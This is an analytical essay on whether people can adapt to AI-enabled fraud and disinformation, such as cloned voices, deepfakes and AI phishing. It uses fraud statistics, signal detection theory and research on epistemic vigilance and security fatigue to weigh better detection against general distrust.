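# Whether people will adapt to AI deception, and what it costs in trust

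## What adapting to AI deception would mean and how it is measured

AI deception is the use of AI-generated text, voice, images or video to make someone believe a false identity, event or claim. Fraud and forgery are far older than AI, and people were doctoring film and sound recordings decades before generative AI. The technology has mainly made deception cheaper. A passable imitation of a particular person used to require a gifted mimic or an editing suite, but now requires only a short recording and a cheap program.

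It is unclear whether people will learn to resist AI deception. They may get better at it with practice, tire of warnings and stop heeding them, or become suspicious of genuine messages, recordings and news as well. People disagree partly because they use "adapt" to mean quite different changes in behaviour, and a study that measures one of these can easily miss the others.

### The forms it takes

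A cloned voice is synthetic speech in the voice of a real person. Scammers use cloned voices to call families, posing as a child or grandchild who is in trouble and needs money at once. Victims of these "distress" calls lost more than $5 million in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Scammers also use cloned voices to pose as chief executives and ask companies for wire transfers.

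A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Criminals use deepfakes in video calls and in advertisements where a celebrity appears to recommend an investment. The FBI also describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not quite match the voice, and a cough can be heard but does not show on the screen. These applicants are usually trying to get into the employer's computer network.

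Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get a click, a password or a payment. People used to be able to spot them by their clumsy wording and by the identical text sent to everyone. A scammer with a chatbot can send an official-sounding email in the name of the target's boss, or keep up thousands of different conversations at once.

Fabricated news targets the general public. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 examples that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated. One image showed Iranian soldiers, one of them with three hands, leading American servicemen away from a crashed stealth bomber. Many other examples were invented government measures, such as a yearly limit on flights and a £750 fine for heating the house after 9pm. Timing can make even a crude claim dangerous. Three days before Ireland's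 presidential election, a deepfake falsely announced that Catherine Connolly, the candidate who went on to win, had withdrawn, according to Newswav's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'*.

One American case from 2026 combines several of these forms. Federal prosecutors in New York charged three foreign nationals over a scheme that took about $129 million. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reported that the group impersonated company executives and lawyers with deepfake voice and video. Hospitals and banks are among the alleged victims, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which gives the sum in Australian dollars. These remain allegations. Brinsa (2026), working from the Justice Department's announcement in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, thinks the fake lawyer's most effective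 move was to give the target a reason not to consult anyone else. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, described a similar loss of nearly €100 million after a bank chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. The Italian loss may belong to the same scheme, so adding the sums could count it twice.

### How much of it there is

AI-generated false content made up 24 per cent of everything Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026, according to the study behind the charity's article *What's the harm?* (October 2026). A year earlier the share would have been 8 per cent. The number of checks in which Full Fact suspected AI also rose, from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

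The figure of "a quarter" is roughly AI's share of notable falsehoods, not the chance that any given post is an AI fake. Fact checkers pick claims that look important and doubtful, and they mostly publish the ones that turn out to be false. The figure also includes suspected cases. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that the fact checkers were certain of AI's involvement in only 33 of the 112 items, and "almost certain" in another 13.

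In the same study, researchers assessed how many of the 112 fakes could do harm. They considered whether a person who believed the fake would come away with a substantially false picture, whether enough people believed it, and whether those believers could act on it and would want to. They judged that 46 (41 per cent) had real potential to cause or contribute to harm, in fields that ran from street violence and financial scams to health. The other 66 had little or none. In 17 cases the claim was only slightly wrong, in 19 the subject was trivial, and in 24 too few people believed it. In the remaining handful, believers lacked the means or the motive to act. The researchers based these judgements on what similar claims had done before, and did not observe the harm itself. Still, the 24 fakes that too few people believed suggest that a fake can be widely seen and have little effect.

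Full Fact's sample has 71 items on politics but only one on fraud, listed under "scams". The best official source on fraud is the FBI, which counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 per cent of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI losses. Business email fraud involving AI came to only $30 million, out of $3 billion for all business email fraud.

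These numbers are limited by what victims notice. A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains information about AI, and someone fully convinced by a cloned voice has no reason to mention cloning. More convincing fakes are therefore less likely to appear in the statistics. The FBI concludes from the gap between AI-linked investment losses and all investment losses that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Victims can also inflate the numbers by blaming AI for a deception that a person carried out without it.

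The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for unreported fraud. It estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025, seven times the FBI's figure (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Its total for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate looks like the FBI count scaled up, which would make it equally dependent on what victims noticed.

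British bank figures classify fraud by whether the customer made the payment. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades the customer to send the money; in unauthorised fraud, the criminal takes it without the customer's consent. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reports that the trade body UK Finance put total losses for 2025 at £1.28 billion, up 4 per cent. Authorised fraud rose 19 per cent to £576.4 million, while unauthorised fraud fell 5 per cent. In the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), authorised fraud rose 22 per cent from a year earlier to £316 million, and unauthorised fraud fell 2 per cent to £343.5 million. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports UK Finance's view that AI has lowered the barrier to entry for criminals. That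 may well be right, but the totals do not separate out fraud that used AI, so they cannot confirm it or show how large the effect is.

The worst gap for the question of adaptation is that all these totals count only successful frauds, and nobody has a count of the calls people hung up on. If criminals make twice as many attempts and people fall for them 40 per cent less often, losses still rise by a fifth, which is about how much British authorised fraud rose. Losses can therefore rise while the public is learning fast, and they could fall without any learning if criminals had moved on to something else.

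### What people mean by adapting

Better detection means catching more fakes without rejecting more genuine items.

General doubt is a greater readiness to call anything fake. It also leads people to catch more fakes, but they reject more genuine messages too.

People can adapt by changing their habits, which doesn't require them to judge whether an item looks or sounds real. For example, someone who gets an urgent call that seems to come from their boss can call the boss on a number they already had to check whether the request is real, however convincing the voice was.

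Public advice appeals to both doubt and habit. The "Take Five to Stop Fraud" campaign, as described in UK Finance's *Fraud report 2026 press release* (2026), tells people to ask themselves "could it be fake?" and says they may refuse or ignore any request. This appeals mostly to doubt. The consumer organisation Which? appeals to habit, advising people to verify claims directly with the organisation or person involved, using contact details they trust.

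Professionals also rely on more than a sharp eye. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues recorded the kinds of evidence that had exposed the 112 fakes, often several per item. Visual or audible glitches were the most common clue, appearing in 68 cases, though fact checkers find them less often than they did three years ago. Fakes also contradicted established facts (63 cases) or lacked any credible report to support them (60). In 32 cases, the person or firm concerned, or another interested party, gave testimony. Watermarks helped in 36 cases, and in 13 of those the mark was invisible without a special tool from Google. Much of this evidence comes from checking, so a reader can't get it just by looking at the picture.

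### Sensitivity and response bias

Better detection and more doubt are hard to tell apart in a simple test, since both make people call more fakes fake. Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators who had to tell aircraft from noise.

If fakes are the signal, the hit rate is the share of fakes that a person flags as fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the person flags. Suppose that every item arouses some degree of suspicion, which follows a bell curve for genuine items and another bell curve of the same width, centered higher, for fakes. The person flags every item above some threshold of suspicion. Two numbers then determine both rates, the distance between the curves relative to their width and the position of the threshold.

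d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The formulas follow from the positions of the two curves and the person's line. If the genuine curve is centred at 0, the fake curve at d', and the line is at k, then the share of fakes above the line gives z(hit rate) = d' − k, and the share of genuine items above it gives z(false alarm rate) = −k. Subtracting the second from the first cancels k and leaves d', the distance between the curves. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives k − d'/2, the distance of the line from the midpoint between the curves.

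Sensitivity, or d', measures how well someone tells fakes from genuine items, regardless of how ready they are to doubt. A person with d' = 0 is guessing. The criterion, c, measures response bias, or how ready someone is to call any item fake. A trusting person, who needs a lot of convincing to call something fake, has a positive c, and a suspicious person has a negative c. Better detection raises d', while more general doubt lowers c.

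Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, explain why a count of correct answers will not do instead. On an even mix of true and false statements, a person who believes everything and a person who believes nothing get the same mark. Their own data come from 19,037 people in 19 countries, who rated ten claims about Russia's war in Ukraine in the spring of 2022. To measure sensitivity they used the chance that a person rates a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. The average was 0.615, equivalent to a d' of only about 0.4 if the bell-curve picture holds. Countries differed little in skill, from 0.56 in Greece to 0.63 in Switzerland, and differed more in bias. On average people leaned towards disbelief. (Gehle and colleagues treat true claims as the signal, so in their tables it is a positive c that marks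 the sceptic.)

These were written claims about a war, with no AI involved, but the distinction between skill and bias also applies to AI deception, and so does a warning from a reanalysis that Gehle and colleagues cite. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of online games meant to build resistance to misinformation. Players came to believe fewer false items because they had become more inclined to answer "disinformation", while their sensitivity had not changed.

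### One reader, before and after a scare

The harm from a change in bias depends on the base rate, the share of items a person meets that are fake. Suppose a reader gets 10,000 messages, of which 100 are fake, and flags 70 per cent of the fakes and 10 per cent of the genuine messages. Then z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d' is about 1.8 and c is about 0.38. This reader is skilled by the standard of the war survey, but flags 990 genuine messages along with the 70 fakes.

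Then a colleague loses money to a cloned voice, which frightens the reader. The reader's hit rate rises to 83 per cent and their false alarm rate to 20 per cent. Since z(83%) is 0.95 and z(20%) is −0.84, d' is still about 1.8, and c has dropped to about −0.06. The reader is no better at telling fakes from genuine messages, but now catches 13 more fakes and doubts 990 more genuine messages.

| Situation | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine messages doubted | Share of flagged messages that are fake |
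|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes in 10,000, before the scare | 70 | 30 | 990 | 6.6% |
| 100 fakes in 10,000, after the scare | 83 | 17 | 1,980 | 4.0% |
| 5,000 fakes in 10,000, before the scare | 3,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 87.5% |
| 5,000 fakes in 10,000, after the scare | 4,150 | 850 | 1,000 | 80.6% |

With 100 fakes, the scare produces 76 extra false alarms for each extra fake caught. It is worthwhile only if missing one fake does more harm than wrongly doubting 76 genuine messages. That is probably true for a finance officer who can wire millions, but probably not for someone looking at invented pictures of politicians, many of them as harmless as most of Full Fact's 112.

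When half of all messages are fake, the same change in the same reader leads to 650 more fakes caught and 500 more false alarms, so the extra suspicion now prevents more errors than it causes. A rate that high may be realistic for some parts of the internet. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, estimates that half of the widely viewed content online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Nobody has a comparable figure for a person's calls from relatives or emails from colleagues, where the true rate is surely far lower. Many laboratory tests also use an even mix of fake and genuine items, which makes suspicion look much more useful than it would be in an ordinary inbox.

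Getting better at telling fake messages from genuine ones helps more, although a low base rate limits this benefit too. If training raises the reader's hit rate from 70 to 83 per cent and leaves the false alarm rate at 10 per cent, d' rises to about 2.2, and the reader catches 13 more fakes without doubting any more genuine messages. Even so, 92 per cent of the messages the reader flags are genuine. For half of the flagged messages to be fake at the original hit rate of 70 per cent, the reader would have to doubt only 70 of the 9,900 genuine ones, which requires a d' of about 3.

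These numbers don't capture changed habits. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 messages ask for money, a password or new bank details, and all 100 fakes are among them. A reader who rings the supposed sender every time, on a known number, makes 200 calls and stops every fake, provided the calls reach the right person. The same reader might do no better than chance on a test of whether isolated clips are real or fake. The habit takes time, and it works only where there is someone to ring. For a news photograph, the nearest equivalent is to look for other reports of the same event.

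### The three positions

Some people expect that practice and new habits, such as ringing back to check who called, will strengthen resistance at least as fast as fakes improve, without much damage to trust in what is genuine. Others think constant vigilance is not worth the effort. They argue that while fakes are rare, checking is a greater burden than the fraud it prevents, so people will sensibly ignore most warnings. A third group expects doubt to become general, because people who cannot tell fakes from the real thing will protect themselves by believing less of everything, including genuine messages, recordings and news.

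## The case that people will adapt

The hopeful position begins with the claim that people are already hard to fool. Its best-known defender is Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris and the author of *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). According to Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, he argues in the book that people resist new ideas by default and are persuaded only by long-standing trust, proven expertise or sound arguments. Mercier also co-wrote the 2010 paper behind much of the book's psychology and a 2023 commentary that applied the same thinking to generative AI. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote reached a similar view of deepfakes by drawing on the history of photography.

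None of them set out to show that people will adapt to AI deception in every form, but their writings contain the makings of an argument that people will:

1. People judge who is speaking as well as what is said, so a fluent or realistic message does not persuade them by itself.
2. Societies have coped with cheap forgery before, by building new norms and institutions.
3. Demand limits the reach of false content, so a bigger supply changes little.
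4. As fakes multiply, sources with a record of reliability become more valuable, and people turn to them.

### Vigilance and stolen identities

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the term "epistemic vigilance" for a set of mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. They reason that talking and listening both take effort, and that people would have stopped listening if liars had cheated them too often. Since humans rely on one another's word more than any other animal does, they conclude that some ability to filter it must have evolved alongside speech. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide only because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

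Part of this vigilance is judging whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. The rest is checking what the speaker says. Listeners have to call up some related beliefs to understand a remark, so noticing that it contradicts those beliefs takes little extra effort. If you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, because doctors train for years.

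There is decent evidence that people are selective about whom and what they trust. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and children become much more selective at about four. In some well-known experiments from the 1990s, participants read invented definitions of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Distracted participants tended to remember false definitions as true, but this effect disappeared when later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter to a reader, such as "Patrick is a good father". Sperber and colleagues conclude that people reserve their vigilance for things of some consequence, though they call several of their own assumptions speculative. In *A cognitive perspective on trust in science*, a thesis that Mercier supervised, Pfänder (2025) found that people who knew nothing about a question took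 agreement among informants as a sign of accuracy, but less so when there were hints that the informants might be biased. In a meta-analysis of news judgements, Pfänder also found that people can generally tell true news from false.

Judging a source helps only if you know who the source is. Mercier once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor, late for an urgent appointment and without a wallet. He explained in Freethink that once he accepted the man was who he said he was, the rest followed logically. A real doctor would have paid the money back. The impostor exploited trust in a reliable kind of source, and a cloned voice works the same way. The more a father trusts his daughter's word, the more useful a good copy of her voice is to a thief.

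People are also poor at catching liars by their manner, even with training and even when the liars are three years old, as Sperber and colleagues concede. They also describe an experiment in which people judged from a photograph whether a face was trustworthy. Judgements after a tenth of a second largely matched those made with no time limit. A deepfake can supply these surface cues.

People can still notice when the content of a message is suspicious. A chief executive's request for a secret transfer to a new account is strange, however familiar the voice. False crowds are harder to detect. In a February 2024 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Mercier said that people often fail to notice when many apparently separate voices all got their information from one place. One person with a chatbot can now create such a crowd in an afternoon.

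*Why people are not as gullible as we think*, Mercier's summary of his book, attributes failures of vigilance to flaws in mechanisms that otherwise work well. That may be right, but a thief can succeed by exploiting one of those flaws. The reviewer in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are more discerning than their reputation suggests, but doubts that this makes deception rare and unsuccessful. That doubt seems justified for impersonation.

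### Doctored photographs and junk email

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) collects precedents for the current alarm about deepfakes. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could now trust the accuracy of a photograph. Two years later, after the fall of the Paris Commune, Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of the Communards' crimes as genuine. He had photographed the streets, posed actors separately, pasted Communards' heads onto the actors' bodies and touched up the joins. Some footage of the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed toy boats. Newspapers routinely altered pictures, and one editor of a photography magazine remarked in 1898 that "everybody" faked.

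The people who made and printed the pictures changed their conduct. Journalists had used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colour to a story. By the late 1890s they had turned it into an insult, as part of an effort to present themselves as a profession committed to facts. News photographers then used it against colleagues who manipulated their photographs. The change took a long time, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite scenes of current scandals in the 1920s.

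Habgood-Coote argues that when we trust a photograph, we rely on a whole practice of making, editing and publishing pictures, much as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who design and maintain thermometers. Deepfakes break the norms of that practice, but people have broken them since the 1840s, so the damage is a matter of degree.

I find this persuasive for newsrooms and much less so for fraud. Viewers in 1930 were probably no better at spotting a pasted head than viewers in 1870, but they were safer because a photographer who cheated could lose a career. A fraudster who phones a pensioner under a stolen name has no reputation to lose. The remedies Habgood-Coote proposes have the same limit. They include making "deepfake" a term of reproach, closing forums and taking down free tools, and they are modelled on a 2014 campaign in which Twitter users exposed accounts that falsely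 claimed to belong to Black people. All of these remedies need a community that can see the offence, which it can't do when the fraud happens in a private phone call.

Junk email is the other precedent people cite. Spam did not end email, and most people now see little of it, but users' judgement is only a small part of the reason. Mail providers block known senders of junk, check whether a server has permission to send for the address it uses, and score what is left with software trained on past junk. Users help by pressing the "report spam" button, and their reports help protect millions of others, most of whom never have to judge the message.

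Spam filtering is a form of adaptation, perhaps the most promising one, but it is weak evidence that individuals will learn to spot fakes. The fakes that get past a filter are the ones that most resemble genuine mail, so users see few of them, and those are hard to recognize. Spammers also adapted, by misspelling telltale words or hiding text inside images, and filter makers had to keep up. A bank or phone company could protect people from cloned voices in a similar way if it can see enough of the fraud, but it sees little of a conversation on an encrypted app.

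### When demand matters and when it does not

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that generative AI would do little to spread misinformation, because a lack of supply had never limited it. False stories are already free and abundant, yet the average internet user reads very few. A small, very active group reads most of them, and its members are unusually partisan or distrustful of institutions. Conspiracy theories are available everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. More supply would matter only if many people were looking for falsehoods and failing to find them.

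They thought better quality would not change much either. Photoshop has long allowed convincing forgery, but forgers often don't bother, perhaps because polish can make a post look less authentic. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that hiring someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, but getting more than a few hundred people on Facebook to read it costs far more.

Some of the optimism also rests on arithmetic. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content before misleading content gained more readings. The ratio is that high only because misleading items are a small share of what people read. If 98 of every 100 news items a person reads are reliable and 2 are misleading, a 1 per cent gain for reliable items adds 0.98 readings, and misleading items need a 49 per cent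 gain to match it. A ratio of 20 corresponds to a misleading share of about 5 per cent, and a ratio of 100 to about 1 per cent. The calculation also treats one extra reading of a true story as making up for one extra reading of a false one, which may be fair for news in general but is clearly wrong for a false report that a candidate has withdrawn.

Full Fact's data fit the demand argument fairly well, since about a fifth of its AI fakes had little or no potential for harm because too few people believed them. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also found that the themes of the fakes closely tracked the mainstream news, apart from some of the conspiracy theories. People who make fakes seem to follow what audiences already care about. But supply probably does matter in the first hours after a disaster or an attack, when people want pictures and hardly any genuine ones exist.

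Fraud, unlike propaganda, doesn't depend on people wanting it or sharing it. A finance officer reads an email that appears to be from the boss because reading such emails is part of the job, so the scammer doesn't have to compete for attention as a propagandist does. Fraud used to be limited by the labour of writing convincingly to each target, and AI removes that limit. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention scams only as a problem that alarm about misinformation might overshadow.

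Cheap automation also weakens the idea, which Sperber and colleagues share, that an alert audience keeps dishonesty from being worthwhile. Suppose one scam call in 1,000 succeeds and takes $2,000, so the average call earns $2. A human caller who costs $5 a call loses money, while software that costs 10 cents a call makes $1.90. If the public becomes ten times harder to fool, the average call earns 20 cents, and the software still makes a profit of 10 cents.

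### The price of a good name

If people can no longer judge a source by its polish, a newspaper that checks its facts or a bank that never asks for passwords should benefit. An experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* gives some support to this idea. Its readers visited the site more after they had struggled to tell AI images from photographs. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, suggested that people would learn that anyone can make slick content and stop treating it as evidence. Mercier thought that people were already good at this.

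But a valuable name also attracts impersonators. In the $129 million American case, the perpetrators posed as lawyers and chief executives because targets trusted them. People also don't reliably turn to good sources when information gets worse. Mercier told Freethink that trust in the media had fallen dramatically, and that modern audiences' main fault is rejecting accurate information. If he is right, a scarcity of good information may make reliable sources more valuable to people who already trust them and do little for anyone else.

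### Learning without feedback

All of this concerns how good people already are, and leaves open whether they will get better. To improve, people normally need to find out when they were wrong. Mercier expects that to happen. Asked about stories that AI makes compelling by lying or exaggerating, he told 80,000 Hours that people "will get feedback" and stop listening. This is plausible for a publisher that an audience returns to every week, but with a single fake, whether people get feedback depends on what they did and what kind of fake it was.

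| What the person did | After a request for money | After a news clip |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a fake | Usually finds out, once the money has gone | Rarely finds out |
| Believed a genuine item | Things go ahead as expected | Seldom any sign |
| Doubted a fake | Usually hears nothing more | Seldom any sign |
| Doubted a genuine item | Often finds out, when the sender tries again | Rarely finds out |

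People get almost no feedback on whether a news clip was real unless a fact checker corrects the clip and they see the correction. Requests for money give better feedback, since people tend to find out both when they trusted a fake request and when they rejected a real one. But losing savings hurts far more than annoying a colleague, so experience will mostly make people more suspicious. They may call more things fake without getting any better at telling fakes from the real thing. Victims who learn that a call was fake also seldom learn which detail, such as a robotic pause, should have given it away, and the next version of the software may not have that flaw.

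People could also learn from each other's mistakes, but they hide them. When Wiblin suggested that amateur share traders boast about gains and hide losses, even from their partners, Mercier agreed that there was probably a reporting bias. Fraud victims have at least as much reason to hide their losses.

Scammers get feedback more often than their targets do. Wiblin raised the possibility that propagandists could use AI to try out many versions of a message, and Mercier replied that they would get no feedback without readers. Scammers get feedback from every attempt, because they can see whether the money arrives. With AI, they can also vary the script, voice and pretext across thousands of calls and within days drop whatever fails, while a target may get one lesson in ten years.

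This is a strong objection to the idea that ordinary people will learn to spot AI deception by looking and listening, but a much weaker one to the idea that organisations will learn. A bank that handles thousands of fraud reports sees patterns that no customer could, and can turn them into a rule such as calling back before changing payment details. People can follow that rule without having learned anything from experience.

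### What each side predicted

Simon, Altay and Mercier quote predictions from 2023 of a "misinformation nightmare" and a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Early in 2024, the World Economic Forum asked 1,400 experts, officials and business leaders about global risks, and they ranked false information as the top risk for the next two years, ahead of war. Mercier said no when asked at about that time whether to worry that AI would make public debate worse, but admitted to knowing little about language models.

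The sceptics did better on elections. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and found that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They are two of the three people who made the 2023 forecast, so they were assessing their own prediction, but I know of no election that year whose result anyone has convincingly attributed to AI. The longer record is similar. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* is an attempt to explain why the apocalypse that seemed imminent in 2018 never came.

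The rise in AI's share of Full Fact's checks does not refute the sceptics either, since forgers may have switched from Photoshop to a quicker tool.

The sceptics underestimated how far the technology would advance. In 2023 Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and stressed how much footage, skill and computing power a good one required. Simon, Altay and Mercier said in a footnote that the possibility of chatbots befriending people at scale and then misleading them was "entirely speculative". By 2026 scammers could clone a voice from a short recording and keep up thousands of conversations at once.

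Warnings about fraud were more accurate. On a podcast from Aventine, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus played a fake speech in which Joe Biden brought back the military draft. He warned that criminals were tricking voters and also imitating relatives' voices to steal money. The FBI's figures for 2025 support his warning about theft, though they link AI to only a small share of complaints.

### What would count against the position

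An election that fakes didn't disrupt is not evidence that people have adapted, and a rise in fraud losses is not evidence that they haven't. The fakes may never have swayed voters, and losses can rise even as people get better at spotting fraud if attempts increase faster. Showing that people adapt requires a test in which the number of attempts is known.

Simulated scam calls, repeated over several years with up-to-date fakes, could produce the strongest evidence against adaptation. If people who had received such calls before fell for them as often as people who had not, they would have learned nothing from the experience. A fall in the scams' success rate would support the case for adaptation only if the same people still accepted genuine calls. If they hung up on both, they would have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real calls from fake ones.

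Two findings about organisations would seriously weaken the hope that new habits and institutions will protect people from AI deception. One is that firms requiring a call back on a known number lose as much to impersonation as similar firms that do not. The other is that staff routinely skip the call when the boss sounds impatient. For news, the demand argument would fail if AI fakes reached and persuaded many people outside the partisan minority that now reads most false stories. The claim about reliability would fail if audiences left careful outlets as fast as careless ones.

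## The case that constant vigilance is not worth the effort

Resisting deception takes time and attention, and people may sensibly decide to spend both on something else. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known case for this view in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), long before voice cloning was cheap. Herley thought users were making a rational choice when they ignored security advice, because following most of it took more effort than it saved. Experts tended to blame laziness or ignorance instead.

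### What the advice costs

Everyone who follows a piece of security advice spends effort on it, often every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Even perfect advice can't save them more than they would have lost, so a year of following it can't be worth more than the harm the attack would otherwise cause in that year.

Suppose an attack hits 1 per cent of users each year, and each victim wastes 10 hours clearing up. Spread over every user and every day of the year, the harm comes to

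10 hours ÷ (100 users × 365 days) = just under 1 second per user per day

Herley puts the break-even point for advice on avoiding the attack at 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than this takes up more of users' time than the attack does, even if it stops the attack completely. If the advice only halves the risk, it has to take less than half a second a day to be worth following.

The same reasoning works for any attack. If a fraction p of users suffer a harm H each year, and some advice lowers p by Δp, then the advice is worth following only if following it for a year costs each user less than Δp × H. Herley complained that people who write security advice ask only whether Δp is above zero, which it nearly always is.

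He then applied the same calculation to phishing. He had earlier estimated American losses to phishing at about $60 million a year, and about 180 million American adults were online, so the average loss was 33 cents a year. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents is less than three minutes' pay. Any advice that took longer than that to follow over a year would cost more than it could save.

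The standard advice to read web addresses carefully kept getting longer. Users learned to distrust addresses made of numbers, so phishers registered misspelled names such as "paypa1". When users learned to look for misspellings, phishers put the real name at the front of an address they controlled, and users had to learn that the owner's name is near the end. Herley assumed that this reading took each user a minute a day. Valuing time at twice the minimum wage, he found that it would cost the country $15.9 billion a year, more than 250 times the $60 million it was meant to save. The result hardly depends on the assumed minute, since the reading would have had to take less than a quarter of a second a day to break even.

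The effort also outweighs the losses when both are measured in time. Phishing caught about 0.37 per cent of users a year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year to phishing but would have spent 365 minutes avoiding it.

These figures also help explain why security experts find warnings more persuasive than users do. A warning describes the harm to a victim. At a victimisation rate of 0.37 per cent, that is about 270 times the average harm per user.

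Herley thought much security advice was good if you looked only at its benefits, and he did not conclude that people should ignore security. He wanted experts to measure how often each kind of harm happens, drop outdated advice, rank the rest and aim it at the people most at risk.

People who ignore advice haven't necessarily weighed it up, though, and those who never thought about it also benefit from ignoring it if it is bad. Herley (2016), in *More is Not the Answer*, replied that it hardly matters whether users judge the tradeoff correctly, since nobody can force them to comply. That is a good reason to expect people to keep ignoring advice, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

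### A limited supply of effort

When asked, employees describe weighing up whether to follow security rules. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 people at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policy. Their decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for them personally, and on what they thought it did for the company. The researchers proposed that each employee has a limited budget of effort for security. Every password rule or encryption step uses up some of it, and when it runs out, people look for ways around the rules. Slides on the same research, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, add that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort.

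If that is right, even a new deepfake warning that can be read in three seconds takes attention away from something else. Herley made the same point about the internet in general, where advertisers and apps already compete for people's spare time. He saw no "unclaimed pools of user effort" for security to draw on.

Some organisations have acted on this idea. *Human-centred security policy*, University College London's account of its own influence, reports that Angela Sasse, one of the three researchers, calculated that following the old password rules was like memorising a new 600-digit number every month. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited that calculation to explain why the centre had changed its guidance.

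People can also grow tired of being vigilant. *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016), from the American standards institute NIST, defines security fatigue as weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. The researchers weren't looking for fatigue when they interviewed people about their computer use, but most of the interviewees felt overwhelmed. One said that people get weary of being "bombarded" with things to watch out for. The researchers found that weary people avoided decisions, picked the easiest option or stopped following the rules.

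The 40 interviews about security fatigue are thin evidence for anything about AI. They took place in early 2011, in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania, according to McNeil (2016), *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*. Interviews can show that people are tired, but not how much money they lose as a result. Still, advice about AI deception seems especially likely to tire people, because anything might be fake. The Take Five campaign suggests that British bank customers ask themselves "could it be fake?", and they could ask that about every message they get. Herley thought that experts who couldn't say clearly which links were suspicious would do better to keep quiet.

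Many of the people NIST interviewed also doubted that anyone would bother to attack them, because they didn't feel important enough and didn't know anyone who had been hacked. They had some reason to think so in 2011, because deceiving a person took another person's time.

### Why scammers sounded absurd

Scam emails about a fortune trapped in West Africa are so well known that people joke about them. On one website that collects them, 51 per cent of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned another West African country. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why a scammer who is willing to lie about everything else doesn't claim to be from Switzerland.

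His answer was that the first email takes almost no effort, but every reply begins a long correspondence. If someone writes back for two weeks and then gets suspicious, the scammer has wasted that time. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people who may pay.

Suppose that a conversation costs the scammer C, and that a successful one brings a net gain of G. Talking to everybody is profitable only if the share of people who would end up paying is greater than

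C ÷ (G + C)

If a scam conversation costs $20 of labour and a success nets $2,000, at least 1 in 101 people contacted has to fall for it for the scammer to break even. If software holds the conversation for 20 cents, about 1 in 10,000 is enough.

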